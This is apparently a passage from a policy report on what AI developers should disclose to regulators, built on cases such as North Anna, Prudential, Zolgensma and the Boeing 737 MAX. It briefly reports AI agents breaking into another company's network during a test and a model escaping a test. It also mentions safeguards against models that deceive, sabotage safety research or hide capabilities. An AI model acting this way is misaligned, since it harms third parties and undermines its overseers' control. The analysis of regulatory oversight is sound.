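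The disagreement over whether the data was merely confirmatory had large financial consequences. EPA calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the human data. Under EPA's penalty policy, that figure would have fallen to about $6.1 million if a judge had found that the withholding had not directly disrupted the agency's work on risks.

In 2005, DuPont settled eight alleged violations for $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the human data was cumulative or whether the water filings had adequately informed the agency.

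The case also gives some support to the argument for less repetition. During the negotiations, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents on PFOA. The agency already had most of the information, and its staff had to sort through the duplicates to find three rat studies from 1997 that DuPont should have reported. After the EPA filed its first complaint, other companies began sending it more reports, including many that the law did not require. Harsh penalties for leaving out the wrong fact can therefore increase the repetition that an exemption is supposed to reduce.

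### The four views applied to one filing

Suppose a developer is filing a safety case for a new model. It uses the previous model's architecture, which the developer has already described to the regulator. Part of the safety argument relies on a biology evaluation of the previous model, which the developer reported last year. The developer has also reported an incident involving that model. An outside evaluator has published a review of the new model, but the developer hasn't sent it to the regulator. One of the new model's safeguards has failed a test, and the developer has told nobody outside the company.

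The architecture is the easiest omission to justify, but if the developer doesn't mention it, the officials can't tell whether the developer kept the old design or forgot to report a new one. One sentence saying that the design hasn't changed would solve this. Omitting last year's biology result is harder to justify, because the officials may remember the result but can't know how the developer has trained the model since.

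The exemptions give different results for the published review. An insurer might be presumed to know about a review that everyone in its field had read, but Rule 56 would require an applicant to put a material one on the record. Under the securities view, a widely read review might already be part of the "total mix". None of these views lets the developer leave out the failed test on the ground that the regulator already knows about it.

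**Illustration: how the four views would treat five facts in one filing**

| Fact | Complete in itself | Material facts only | File everything relevant, but cite earlier filings | Leave out what the regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged architecture | Describe it briefly and cite the full description | Leave it out unless it bears on the decision | Cite the earlier description exactly | Leave it out |
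| Last year's biology evaluation | Give the result, explain why it still applies and cite the record | Report it, because the safety argument relies on it | Cite the record and discuss the result in a new summary | Leave out the result, but report relevant changes to the model |
| Incident already reported | Describe the incident and the fix next to the claim they affect | Report whatever would significantly change the reader's picture | Cite the report and cover the incident in the summary | Leave out what the deciding officials know, but report anything learned since |
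| Published outside review | Summarise the findings, including any criticism, and cite the review | Report important findings that readers are unlikely to know | Submit the review and discuss it in the summary | Leave it out only if the deciding officials know it or can be expected to |
| Unreported failed safeguard test | Report the failure, any fix and any new test | Report it if it is material, as it almost certainly is | File the full results and discuss them in the summary | Report it in full |

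## Who decides what is material, and whether silence is a breach

Under all four views, the developer would have to report its failed safeguard test, but only if someone at the company recognised that the test mattered. Disclosure rules differ in who judges whether information matters. A regulator can leave that decision to the company, list what the company must report, or require it to report anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

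US nuclear law leaves part of the decision to the operator. Under the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), an operator breaks the duty in 10 CFR 50.9(b) to volunteer safety information only if it fails to report something it has identified as significant. An operator that finds a cracked pipe but honestly doesn't recognize that it is significant has not broken that duty.

Some companies still called the rule vague and predicted that cautious operators would flood the NRC with information. The Commission replied in a draft explanation of the rule, which its secretary returned to staff with corrections in *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987). It argued that operators did not have to predict what officials would consider material, because they only had to report what they themselves recognised as significant. It also expected there to be objective signs of whether an operator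 had recognised that information was significant. At an AI developer, such signs might include an urgent message to the chief executive or engineers replacing a filter overnight.

An honest company can easily apply this standard, but the standard also favours a company whose staff avoid asking what a bad result means or writing down the answer.

A list removes that advantage, since a company must report a listed event whatever it thinks of the event. But a list covers only the events its writers foresaw. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later.

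In August OpenAI called for California's law to go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. California has to revisit the law every year, so legislators can add break-ins to the list, but the change would apply only to future incidents.

### Prudential's meeting with its regulator

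Principle 11 of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, applied whether or not anyone had foreseen the event. It required firms to deal with the FSA openly and cooperatively, and to disclose anything about the firm "of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". The best-known case concerns the insurer Prudential, which in early 2010 tried to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion.

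According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013), Prudential's directors agreed on 31 January 2010 that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that the FSA was one possible source. The next day their adviser, Credit Suisse, told them to approach the regulator by 3 February. The directors considered this premature, and the date for the approach slipped repeatedly as the timetable changed.

On 12 February, Prudential's chief executive Tidjane Thiam and another director explained the company's strategy to FSA supervisors at an annual meeting. The supervisors asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise money. The directors discussed expansion in Asia at length without mentioning AIA. On the same day, Prudential sent AIG a revised proposal that named the price. The FSA learned of the bid on 27 February, after the media reported it.

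The FSA fined Prudential's UK insurance subsidiary £16 million for breaching Principle 11. It also fined the parent company £14 million under the rules for listed companies, and censured Thiam.

Prudential objected that the principle was too broad for anyone to tell in advance what it required. The FSA's own guidance set a minimum standard of discussing a change of control before signing a formal agreement, and Prudential told the FSA before it signed. Prudential also argued that a firm should not have to report a deal until the deal was highly likely, and that in mid-February this one was only possible.

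The FSA replied that its guidance only illustrated the principle, and that likelihood was one consideration alongside potential impact. This resembles the balance of probability and magnitude in *Basic v. Levinson*, with harm to the financial system in place of gain to shareholders. To pay for AIA, Prudential planned to raise £14.5 billion from its shareholders, when the whole company was worth £15.2 billion. Even a modest chance of a transaction that size would matter to Prudential's supervisors.

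Prudential had a fair point that the duty had no clear start date, since "the earliest opportunity" could mean almost any day in January or February. Its position on the 12 February meeting was much weaker, because a firm doesn't need detailed guidance to work out that officials asking about its plans in Asia would want to hear about a $35.5 billion purchase there. The FSA accepted that the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless. Prudential withdrew its appeal, so no tribunal decided whether the principle was clear enough to support the fine.

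Applied to AI, Principle 11 would cover a developer that discussed cybersecurity with the AI Office for an hour without mentioning that one of its agents had broken out of a test the week before. The AI Office would not need to show that the omission made any of the developer's statements misleading. However, the FSA tied its test to its continuous contact with the firms it supervised, which gave them a fair idea of what it wanted to know. The AI Office's compliance dialogues could give large developers a similar understanding. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly receives short summaries, would find it harder to show that a developer should have known what it expected.

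### The fault at North Anna

A US nuclear case went further than Prudential's by treating silence as a false statement. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build the North Anna nuclear power station in Virginia, at a site with a geological fault. A licensing board within the NRC found that the company had made 12 false statements between 1968 and 1973. The board's penalties were the most severe in its 13-year history, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975).

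On review, the Commission upheld seven findings that VEPCO had made false statements, cleared it of 12 other charges and set the penalty at $32,500. The decision covered omissions as well as written statements. VEPCO had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permit, and had not given officials reports by its own geology consultant.

Everyone in the case accepted that VEPCO had believed its statements and had not meant to deceive anyone, but the Commission held that this did not matter. It counted silence on issues of major importance to a licensing decision as a "material false statement" under the Atomic Energy Act, and judged materiality by whether a reasonable member of its staff should consider the information in doing their job. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the order in full in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear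 Regulatory Commission* (1978). By contrast, an investor suing under the provision in *Macquarie* could not have won on silence alone.

In a related proceeding, an NRC appeal board had ruled that the site was stable and that VEPCO could run the plant without undue risk to the public. The fault was therefore material even though it did not stop the project. Under the *Therasense* test for patents, VEPCO would probably have escaped penalty, because it had not meant to deceive anyone and the project went ahead.

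The NRC's lower threshold makes more sense for safety. Officials could learn that the fault was harmless only by investigating it, which they could do only if they knew about it. A company that leaves out a fault it considers harmless has replaced the regulator's analysis with its own. An AI developer would be doing the same if it left out a run in which its model crossed a red line, on the grounds that its engineers had attributed the result to a faulty test.

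The case also shows a limit to the duty. The Commission cleared VEPCO of two charges based on a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated properly. By the same reasoning, an outside evaluator's honest and careful judgement that a model can't help build a weapon would not be a false statement just because it turned out to be wrong. The court added that an applicant could not use the Commission's reasoning to disguise a false statement as an opinion.

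### A low threshold with graded penalties

In 1987 the NRC turned the North Anna decision into a rule. Under 10 CFR 50.9(a), the information that an applicant or operator gives the Commission, and the records that the Commission requires it to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A similar rule for companies that handle certain radioactive materials, reproduced in eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, still had the same wording in July 2026.

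The Commission also stopped calling most failures "material false statements". Most people take that phrase to mean lying, but since the North Anna decision it had covered honest mistakes too. A few commenters on the draft rule wanted to keep the label, arguing that the stigma gave companies a reason to report fully. The Commission thought people might instead withhold information for fear of being branded as liars. It reserved the label for egregious cases, such as knowingly filing something false or incomplete.

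Chilk also writes that the Commission would grade violations partly by how careless the company was and partly by what officials would have done with the right information.

| Grade | What officials would probably have done with complete and accurate information |
|---|---|
| Severity Level II | Taken regulatory action, such as ordering the company to justify keeping its licence, or adopted a different regulatory position |
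| Severity Level III | Reconsidered their position, or made substantial further inquiries |
| Severity Level IV | Less than this, though the information was of more than minor significance |

The Commission could classify a failure as Level II, regardless of its effect, if it involved careless disregard by a company official. It reserved Level I for the most serious cases.

This arrangement separates two decisions that securities law tends to combine. A fairly low threshold determines what the company must disclose, and the effect on the regulator's decision helps determine how serious an omission is. For example, if an AI developer left out one failure in forty runs, the omission might be at Level III because the officials would have asked for more tests. If those tests would probably have stopped the release, it would be at Level II. In either case, the developer couldn't defend its silence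 by arguing that the model would have passed anyway.

The Commission also generally would not punish an error that a company found and corrected promptly, before officials relied on it or asked about it. A reviewer's request for clarification did not by itself mean that the original filing was incomplete. Without these allowances, companies would have been safest sending everything they had.

### The altered data behind Zolgensma

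A drug company's delay in 2019 raised the question of how long a company may investigate a problem before telling the regulator. The drug, Zolgensma, is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant mortality. At $2.1 million a dose, it was the most expensive drug in the world (Dyer, 2019). The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019 for children under two.

On 28 June the manufacturer, a Novartis subsidiary called AveXis, told the agency that someone had manipulated some of the early animal-study data in its application. AveXis reportedly learned of the problem in March, according to SMA News Today's *FDA Issues No Fines for Data Problems in Zolgensma's Application*, which would be at least seven weeks before the approval.

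The FDA found no evidence that anyone had altered the human data, and it continued to consider Zolgensma safe and effective, BioPharma Dive reported. It criticized AveXis for reporting the manipulation late. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics division, said the company had known about it before the approval and told the agency only afterwards. The FDA stressed that manufacturers are responsible for submitting complete and accurate information.

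Novartis said the investigation had been highly complex. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, its staff had to compare data by hand with the original sheets and cage cards for individual mice, and find experts to assess the effect. The explanation is plausible, but it justifies the delay only if a company should find out how much a problem matters before reporting it. AveXis could have told the FDA in one paragraph that it had found signs of manipulation and was still investigating. The FDA could then have decided itself whether to wait.

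The FDA closed the case in March 2020 without regulatory action (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). AveXis paid no penalty even though it knew about the manipulation while the FDA was deciding, whereas VEPCO paid one despite not knowing that its statements were false. Both companies had much the same duty to be complete and accurate, so a company's incentive to speak up depends heavily on whether the regulator chooses to enforce that duty.

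Novartis changed its own practice, promising in *AveXis data integrity* (2019) to tell the FDA within five business days of its quality staff receiving any credible allegation about the integrity of data affecting a pending application. The company has to decide only whether the allegation is credible before reporting it, and can work out its importance later. An AI developer could make a similar promise about its evaluations. If an engineer credibly reported that a test had run without the tools customers would have, the regulator would hear about it within a week, even if the corrected result took two months.

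### What a list for AI might contain

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much longer list than California's. The proposal came partly from inside the industry, since some of the group worked at Google DeepMind. Developers would report the results of internal and external safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents, and "near misses" in which harm did not occur. They would also report when they had not adopted their own safety procedures, or when those procedures did not work.

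Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, only governments would receive details of how developers build and train their models. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive information on risks and safeguards, so a developer would have to share its own failures to learn about those of others. Kolt and colleagues admit that these two kinds of information overlap, because describing a safeguard can reveal how a model works.

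The list is more detailed for cybersecurity and biology. It includes any incident in which someone used a system to access an unauthorised network. The Hugging Face attack, which happened two years after the list was written, nearly fits that description. The table applies this list and the other standards to three events.

**Illustration: whether a developer would have to report three events**

| Event | The company's own recognition, as in 10 CFR 50.9(b) | California's incident list | Kolt and colleagues' list | Reasonable expectation, as in Principle 11 |
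|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a red line in one of 40 runs | Only if the company identified it as significant | No | Yes, with the evaluation results | Yes, at least before a decision on release |
| A fault turns off misuse monitoring for two days, and nobody exploits it | Only if the company identified it as significant | Probably not | Yes, as a procedure that failed | Probably |
| A model breaks into another company's network during a test, and nobody is hurt | Yes, since the company could hardly fail to see its significance | Probably not | Yes, as a cybersecurity incident | Yes, and quickly |

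A long list of what to disclose still leaves the developer some discretion. Kolt and colleagues do not settle when developers should report, or whether a date or a capability level should trigger a report. They also note that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, called for "information, reports, or records" on training without specifying their contents. A developer could therefore have complied with either a thorough report or a thin one.

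*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses the more general question of when regulators should write specific rules. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

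The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want close oversight from the start.

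The assumption that regulators have limited expertise supports both a general duty to disclose and a list of required disclosures. A regulator that doesn't understand the technology can't write a good list. But it will also struggle to show what it would reasonably have expected to be told, so a duty like Principle 11 could become a test of the developer's own judgement. A small, overworked regulator may therefore learn less from a good principle than from a mediocre list.

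The NRC eventually combined the approaches. After the North Anna decision, it wrote specific reporting rules for many kinds of safety information and kept the general duty in 10 CFR 50.9(b) for whatever those rules missed. The Commission had warned in that decision that "no specific set of regulations, however carefully drawn" could cover every circumstance. An AI regulator could likewise list evaluations, break-ins and failed safeguards now, and require developers to report anything else the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. The general duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the regulator could then have added such attacks to its list.

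### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 concerned a threshold the developer had written itself. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation.

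OpenAI disputed the allegation, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and saying that the safety report released with the model had clarified it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and internal experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

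The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

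OpenAI wrote the threshold, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the result. Each step may have been reasonable. But if a developer can decide what its framework means in the same document that announces a release, the framework does little to constrain the release. OpenAI calls its explanation a clarification, but a critic could call it a material change, which SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish and justify.

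The good-faith exception may not resolve the dispute either, because it covers statements and does not appear to protect a developer that has failed to follow its framework. If the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith would be a defense to only part of the case.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report explaining why it had not applied the extra safeguards. Other developers may have noticed that a vaguer report would have given critics less evidence.

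### Whether liability rewards saying less

A ban on misleading statements, like the one in SB 53, can give a developer an incentive to say less. Specifying what a report must contain weakens that incentive, but only if someone is likely to notice an omission.

Suppose a developer could make ten specific claims about its safety tests, and each has a 2% chance of bringing a $1 million penalty for being misleading. The expected cost is $200,000. If the developer makes only three of the claims, the cost falls to $60,000, saving $140,000. Now suppose the law requires all ten claims and treats omitting seven as one violation, with the same $1 million penalty. Omitting them still saves money unless the chance of being penalized for the omission is above 14%. If a good-faith exception cuts the risk on each claim to 0.5%, omitting the seven saves only $35,000, and any chance of a penalty above 3.5%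 makes disclosure cheaper.

So specifying what developers must disclose closes much of the gap, particularly when the law is lenient about honest mistakes and an auditor can see the full records. New York now has neither an express rule on omissions nor an audit like the one Illinois will require.

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If a model crosses a red line in one test run in forty on average, a developer that makes only ten runs has a 22% chance of seeing it happen. The developer will usually have no crossing to report, and its report will still be accurate and complete.

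The regulator has to require a minimum amount of testing as well as disclosure of the results. The European Code of Practice partly addresses this by making developers describe the time and resources they gave their testers. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability for what they report, as some environmental and financial laws do, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Such protection should probably cover only the act of reporting. If a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous release by disclosing the danger, it would have a reason to report it and release the model anyway.

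On balance, liability for misleading statements does not justify abandoning disclosure duties, but it is a good reason not to rely on that liability alone. The NRC's lenient treatment of prompt corrections seems worth copying. California lets a developer amend an incident report but does not promise leniency in return, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the first version alone.

### Evidence that would settle the question

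Published reports cannot show how well developers judge what is material, because they contain only what the developers chose to include. To check, a regulator or auditor would need the full test records for several models. It could then mix the results each developer reported with those the developer left out, remove the labels, and ask experienced officials which ones they would have wanted to see.

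If the officials picked few of the omitted results, that would support leaving the decision to developers. For example, if they wanted none of 200 omitted results chosen at random, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the omitted results were material. If the officials picked many, the regulator would have a reason to write a list, and the results they picked would show what to put on it. If the officials disagreed about most of the results, Prudential's objection would apply with some force to AI, because a developer can't be expected to predict what a regulator would want to know if the regulator's own staff can't agree on it.

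The AI Office could run an easier check by comparing a developer's Model Report with the transparency report it published in California for the same model. The developer knew the same facts when it wrote both. Trade secrets and security would account for some of the differences, and the developer should be able to explain those. If any other unfavourable result appeared only in the Model Report, the developer would have left it out of the California report, where the law allows a summary.

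Testing whether liability discourages disclosure would take longer. Researchers could count the specific, checkable claims in developers' reports, and the runs behind each evaluation, before and after New York's law takes effect in January. Fewer claims would suggest that developers were disclosing less, and fewer runs would suggest that they were testing less thoroughly. Models and testing methods will also change over that period, so only a large fall would be convincing.

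## Whether a regulator knows what is in its files

The AI Office would learn something from comparing a Model Report with a Californian transparency report only if an official there read both. The rules that let a developer cite or omit an earlier filing also depend on officials reading it, and the people who make a given decision may never open a document their agency holds. In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, one group of officials made its decision without knowing a fact that Boeing had given to their colleagues.

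### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a more fuel-efficient version of the older 737 NG. Its larger engines changed how it flew, and its nose tended to rise in one test manoeuvre, a sharp turn at high speed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Airline pilots would not normally fly that manoeuvre, so MCAS at first seemed to matter little to them.

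The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards and how much training pilots of the older model would need. A separate group made each decision, with its own staff and reporting lines, according to the facts Boeing accepted in a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could activate only in high-speed turns, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound.

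Boeing later extended MCAS to work at speeds as low as 0.2 times the speed of sound, a range that covers nearly all of an ordinary flight, including the minutes around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff responsible for airworthiness about the change, but not the FAA's training group. In August 2016, the training group provisionally decided that pilots needed only training they could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing had wanted this result because requiring simulator training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

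In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them corrected the training group's understanding. Boeing staff twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft, saying it operated outside normal flight. The group published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and the pilots' manuals left it out too. Boeing admitted that its employees had conspired to defraud the training group, though a federal jury later acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud.

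On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The training group learned only after this crash that MCAS could activate at low speed. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had extended MCAS by August 2016, but the Boeing pilots who dealt with the training group did not find out until November. For those three months, the group relied on an outdated account that the people who had supplied it apparently still believed. Deception therefore does not explain why the group was wrong in August, though it does explain why the group had not learned of the change by the time of the first crash.

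A rule that treats what one part of an agency knows as known to the whole agency would not address this problem. Under the Insurance Act's test, an insurer ought to know what one employee knows and should have passed on. Boeing could have used a test like that to argue that it didn't need to tell the training group what it had told the airworthiness staff. The argument would have been weak because Boeing had given the group a different account, but it might have succeeded for a company that had never mentioned MCAS to the group.

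### Scattered and outdated documents

Even the airworthiness staff may not have understood the information they had. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". But it also found that officials had difficulty recognising the implications of the information because it was fragmented and went to disconnected groups.

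Because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an approved aircraft, many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of documents about the 737 NG. As a result, the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The team concluded that FAA technical staff would not have learned key details from these documents, such as which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabiliser. Some officials had also received briefings, but the team could not see what those briefings contained.

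The team believed that fully informed staff would probably have asked for a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser. It also thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The team was judging with hindsight, but its members certify aircraft professionally.

Some of the documents were also out of date. Boeing's safety assessment covered a version of the MCAS requirements that contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in the next version, and the FAA certified the aircraft with the version after that. Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case. Even a citation to the exact page would have led an official to an analysis of software that Boeing had since changed.

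Other information never reached the FAA, which received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment. The detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in internal documents. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

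However, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in an internal simulator test and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020. In that time, at the same rate, the stabiliser would have moved more than twice as far as Boeing assumed. Boeing had no duty to share the test with the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the test result comes from Boeing's own records.

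The FAA also had few people to read what it did receive. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that approved documents on the FAA's behalf. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. It first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and then delegated it to Boeing's unit, so Boeing employees might have reviewed even a better document.

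The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA refuse any description of an aircraft function that is fragmented among several documents. But it accepted that a company may record its safety analyses in more than one document if the documents are well organised and analyse the function as a whole. The FAA had no single up-to-date account of MCAS to direct its staff to the other documents. If Boeing had written one, it could have left most of the detail in the older files.

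### When courts ask if the FDA was fully informed

Lawsuits over drug labels have required US courts to decide what counts as informing an agency. Patients can sue a drug company under state law for failing to warn them of a danger. The company has a defence if the FDA would have refused the warning, because the company could not then have obeyed both state and federal law.

*Merck v. Albrecht* concerned Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug. Some patients who took it suffered unusual thigh bone fractures. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) explains that the original label did not warn of these fractures, and that Merck applied to change it in 2008. The FDA let Merck list the fractures as an adverse reaction but rejected the company's fuller warning. In 2011 the agency ordered Merck to add a warning, according to Chanrobles' *Merck Sharp & Dohme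 Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019).

The justices agreed to hear a question that described the FDA's awareness of the possible link as "undisputed", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2018). The Court required more than awareness. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), a manufacturer must show that it "fully informed the FDA of the justifications for the warning", and that the FDA then told it that it would not approve the warning. A judge decides whether the manufacturer has shown this. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met this standard.

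The first requirement matters because an agency can know about a risk without having the evidence for it. For instance, the FDA might know that some patients had broken their thigh bones, but not how many, or why doctors suspected the drug. The second requirement, that the agency reply, matters because an agency that explains why it is refusing a warning has probably read the application, while one that doesn't reply may have filed it without reading it.

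Replies can be ambiguous, though. Merck's draft had called the injuries "stress fractures", and the patients argued that the FDA had objected to that description, not to the idea of a warning. An AI developer could cause similar confusion by reporting "unexpected tool use" when its model had broken into a server. The regulator would have a report of the incident but might well not understand what had happened.

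The Court refers to what the manufacturer told the FDA, so it is unclear whether information from others counts. According to Certpool's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Doris Albrecht, et al*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote a separate opinion, which two other justices joined. He pointed out that the FDA must act on new information about a drug's risks, whoever supplies it. If the agency considers the information and doesn't ask for a label change, he reasoned, it has presumably decided that none is justified.

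Families claimed in *In re Zofran* (2023) that the anti-nausea drug Zofran had caused birth defects and that its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had not given the FDA some animal studies from Japan. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company because it did not think the studies would have changed the FDA's position. By the time of the ruling, the FDA had received the studies and had still approved a label without the warning the families wanted.

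So a manufacturer can sometimes keep its defence even if it said nothing about a study, and the evidence matters more than who delivered it. This is a sensible way to settle a lawsuit afterwards, but it gives a developer little guidance in advance. The First Circuit could see what the FDA did once it had the studies, while a developer deciding whether to leave a test out of its September safety case can only guess what the regulator would do with it.

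### When a regulator receives too much

Companies can also leave officials uninformed by sending them too much information. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients with spinal injuries sued a consultant who had helped a company get FDA clearance for its bone screws. The agency had twice refused to clear the device for use in the spine. It cleared the device's parts after a new application said they were for arm and leg bones, but surgeons used them in spines.

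The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patients from suing over an alleged fraud on the FDA. It reasoned in part that applicants who feared such lawsuits would send the agency "a deluge of information that the Administration neither wants nor needs". The Court made this prediction without measurements, but the unnecessary reports that the EPA received after its complaint against DuPont give it some support.

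There seems to be little direct evidence of how often safety officials miss facts in long filings. The closest experiments involve scientific peer reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three research papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the British Medical Journal. On average, reviewers reported fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper, and training helped only slightly.

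The papers were short, so length can't explain those results. An official reading a 300-page safety case might do worse. But officials can question the developer and divide the work among specialists, while a peer reviewer usually works alone and unpaid.

Repetition can also make readers miss what has changed. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording substantially tended to have lower share returns afterwards, but investors did not react when the reports came out, probably because most of them did not compare the new report with the old one, even though they had money at stake.

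A developer that resubmits its whole March filing in September with one changed figure on page 140 could unintentionally hide the change. The changelog that the European Code of Practice requires would help only if its entries were complete. Boeing, for example, revised its 737 NG documents for the 737 MAX, but its certification plans still did not describe the extension of MCAS, a flight-control system, to low speeds.

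### What AI regulators can read

The AI Office has a better chance of reading its filings than the FAA office had, because few companies build frontier models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected no more than 15 such developers. If 15 developers each sent three Model Reports or updates a year, and each report had 300 pages and cited another 2,000, the AI Office would receive or have to look up about 103,500 pages a year. At 20 pages an hour, reading them all would take a little over three full-time officials.

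The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, so the office could probably spare three readers, but finding readers who can understand the material is harder. The staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many duties besides frontier safety. Someone who can judge a biology evaluation may not be able to judge one on cyberattacks. If the office gives each specialist only the relevant chapters, it risks repeating the FAA's mistake, because a weakness in the monitoring system could undermine the safety argument in every chapter.

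California's Office of Emergency Services handles earthquakes and wildfires and does not have long experience evaluating AI models. SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports that developers send. The office must also restrict access to developers' reports on internal use to staff who need to know. This protects secrets, but an official reviewing an incident might not have read the developer's earlier internal-use report on the same risk. The developer should therefore cite that earlier report in its incident report, so that the official knows to ask for it.

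New York's office won't start work until the state's law takes effect in January, so nobody knows yet how well it will read its filings. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and examines their cybersecurity. The department will probably have to hire people who can evaluate models, or pay outsiders to do it.

### What AI regulators can share

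These bodies have limited power to pass information to one another. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that adequately protects it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it could receive information this way.

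The institute has no legal power to demand documents. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and these largely determine what it can pass on. In 2024 it tested models jointly with its American counterpart before their release, which shows that governments can share sensitive findings when the developer consents.

California's law lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. The law does not mention foreign governments, so the federal government could receive an incident report without EU or UK officials knowing about it.

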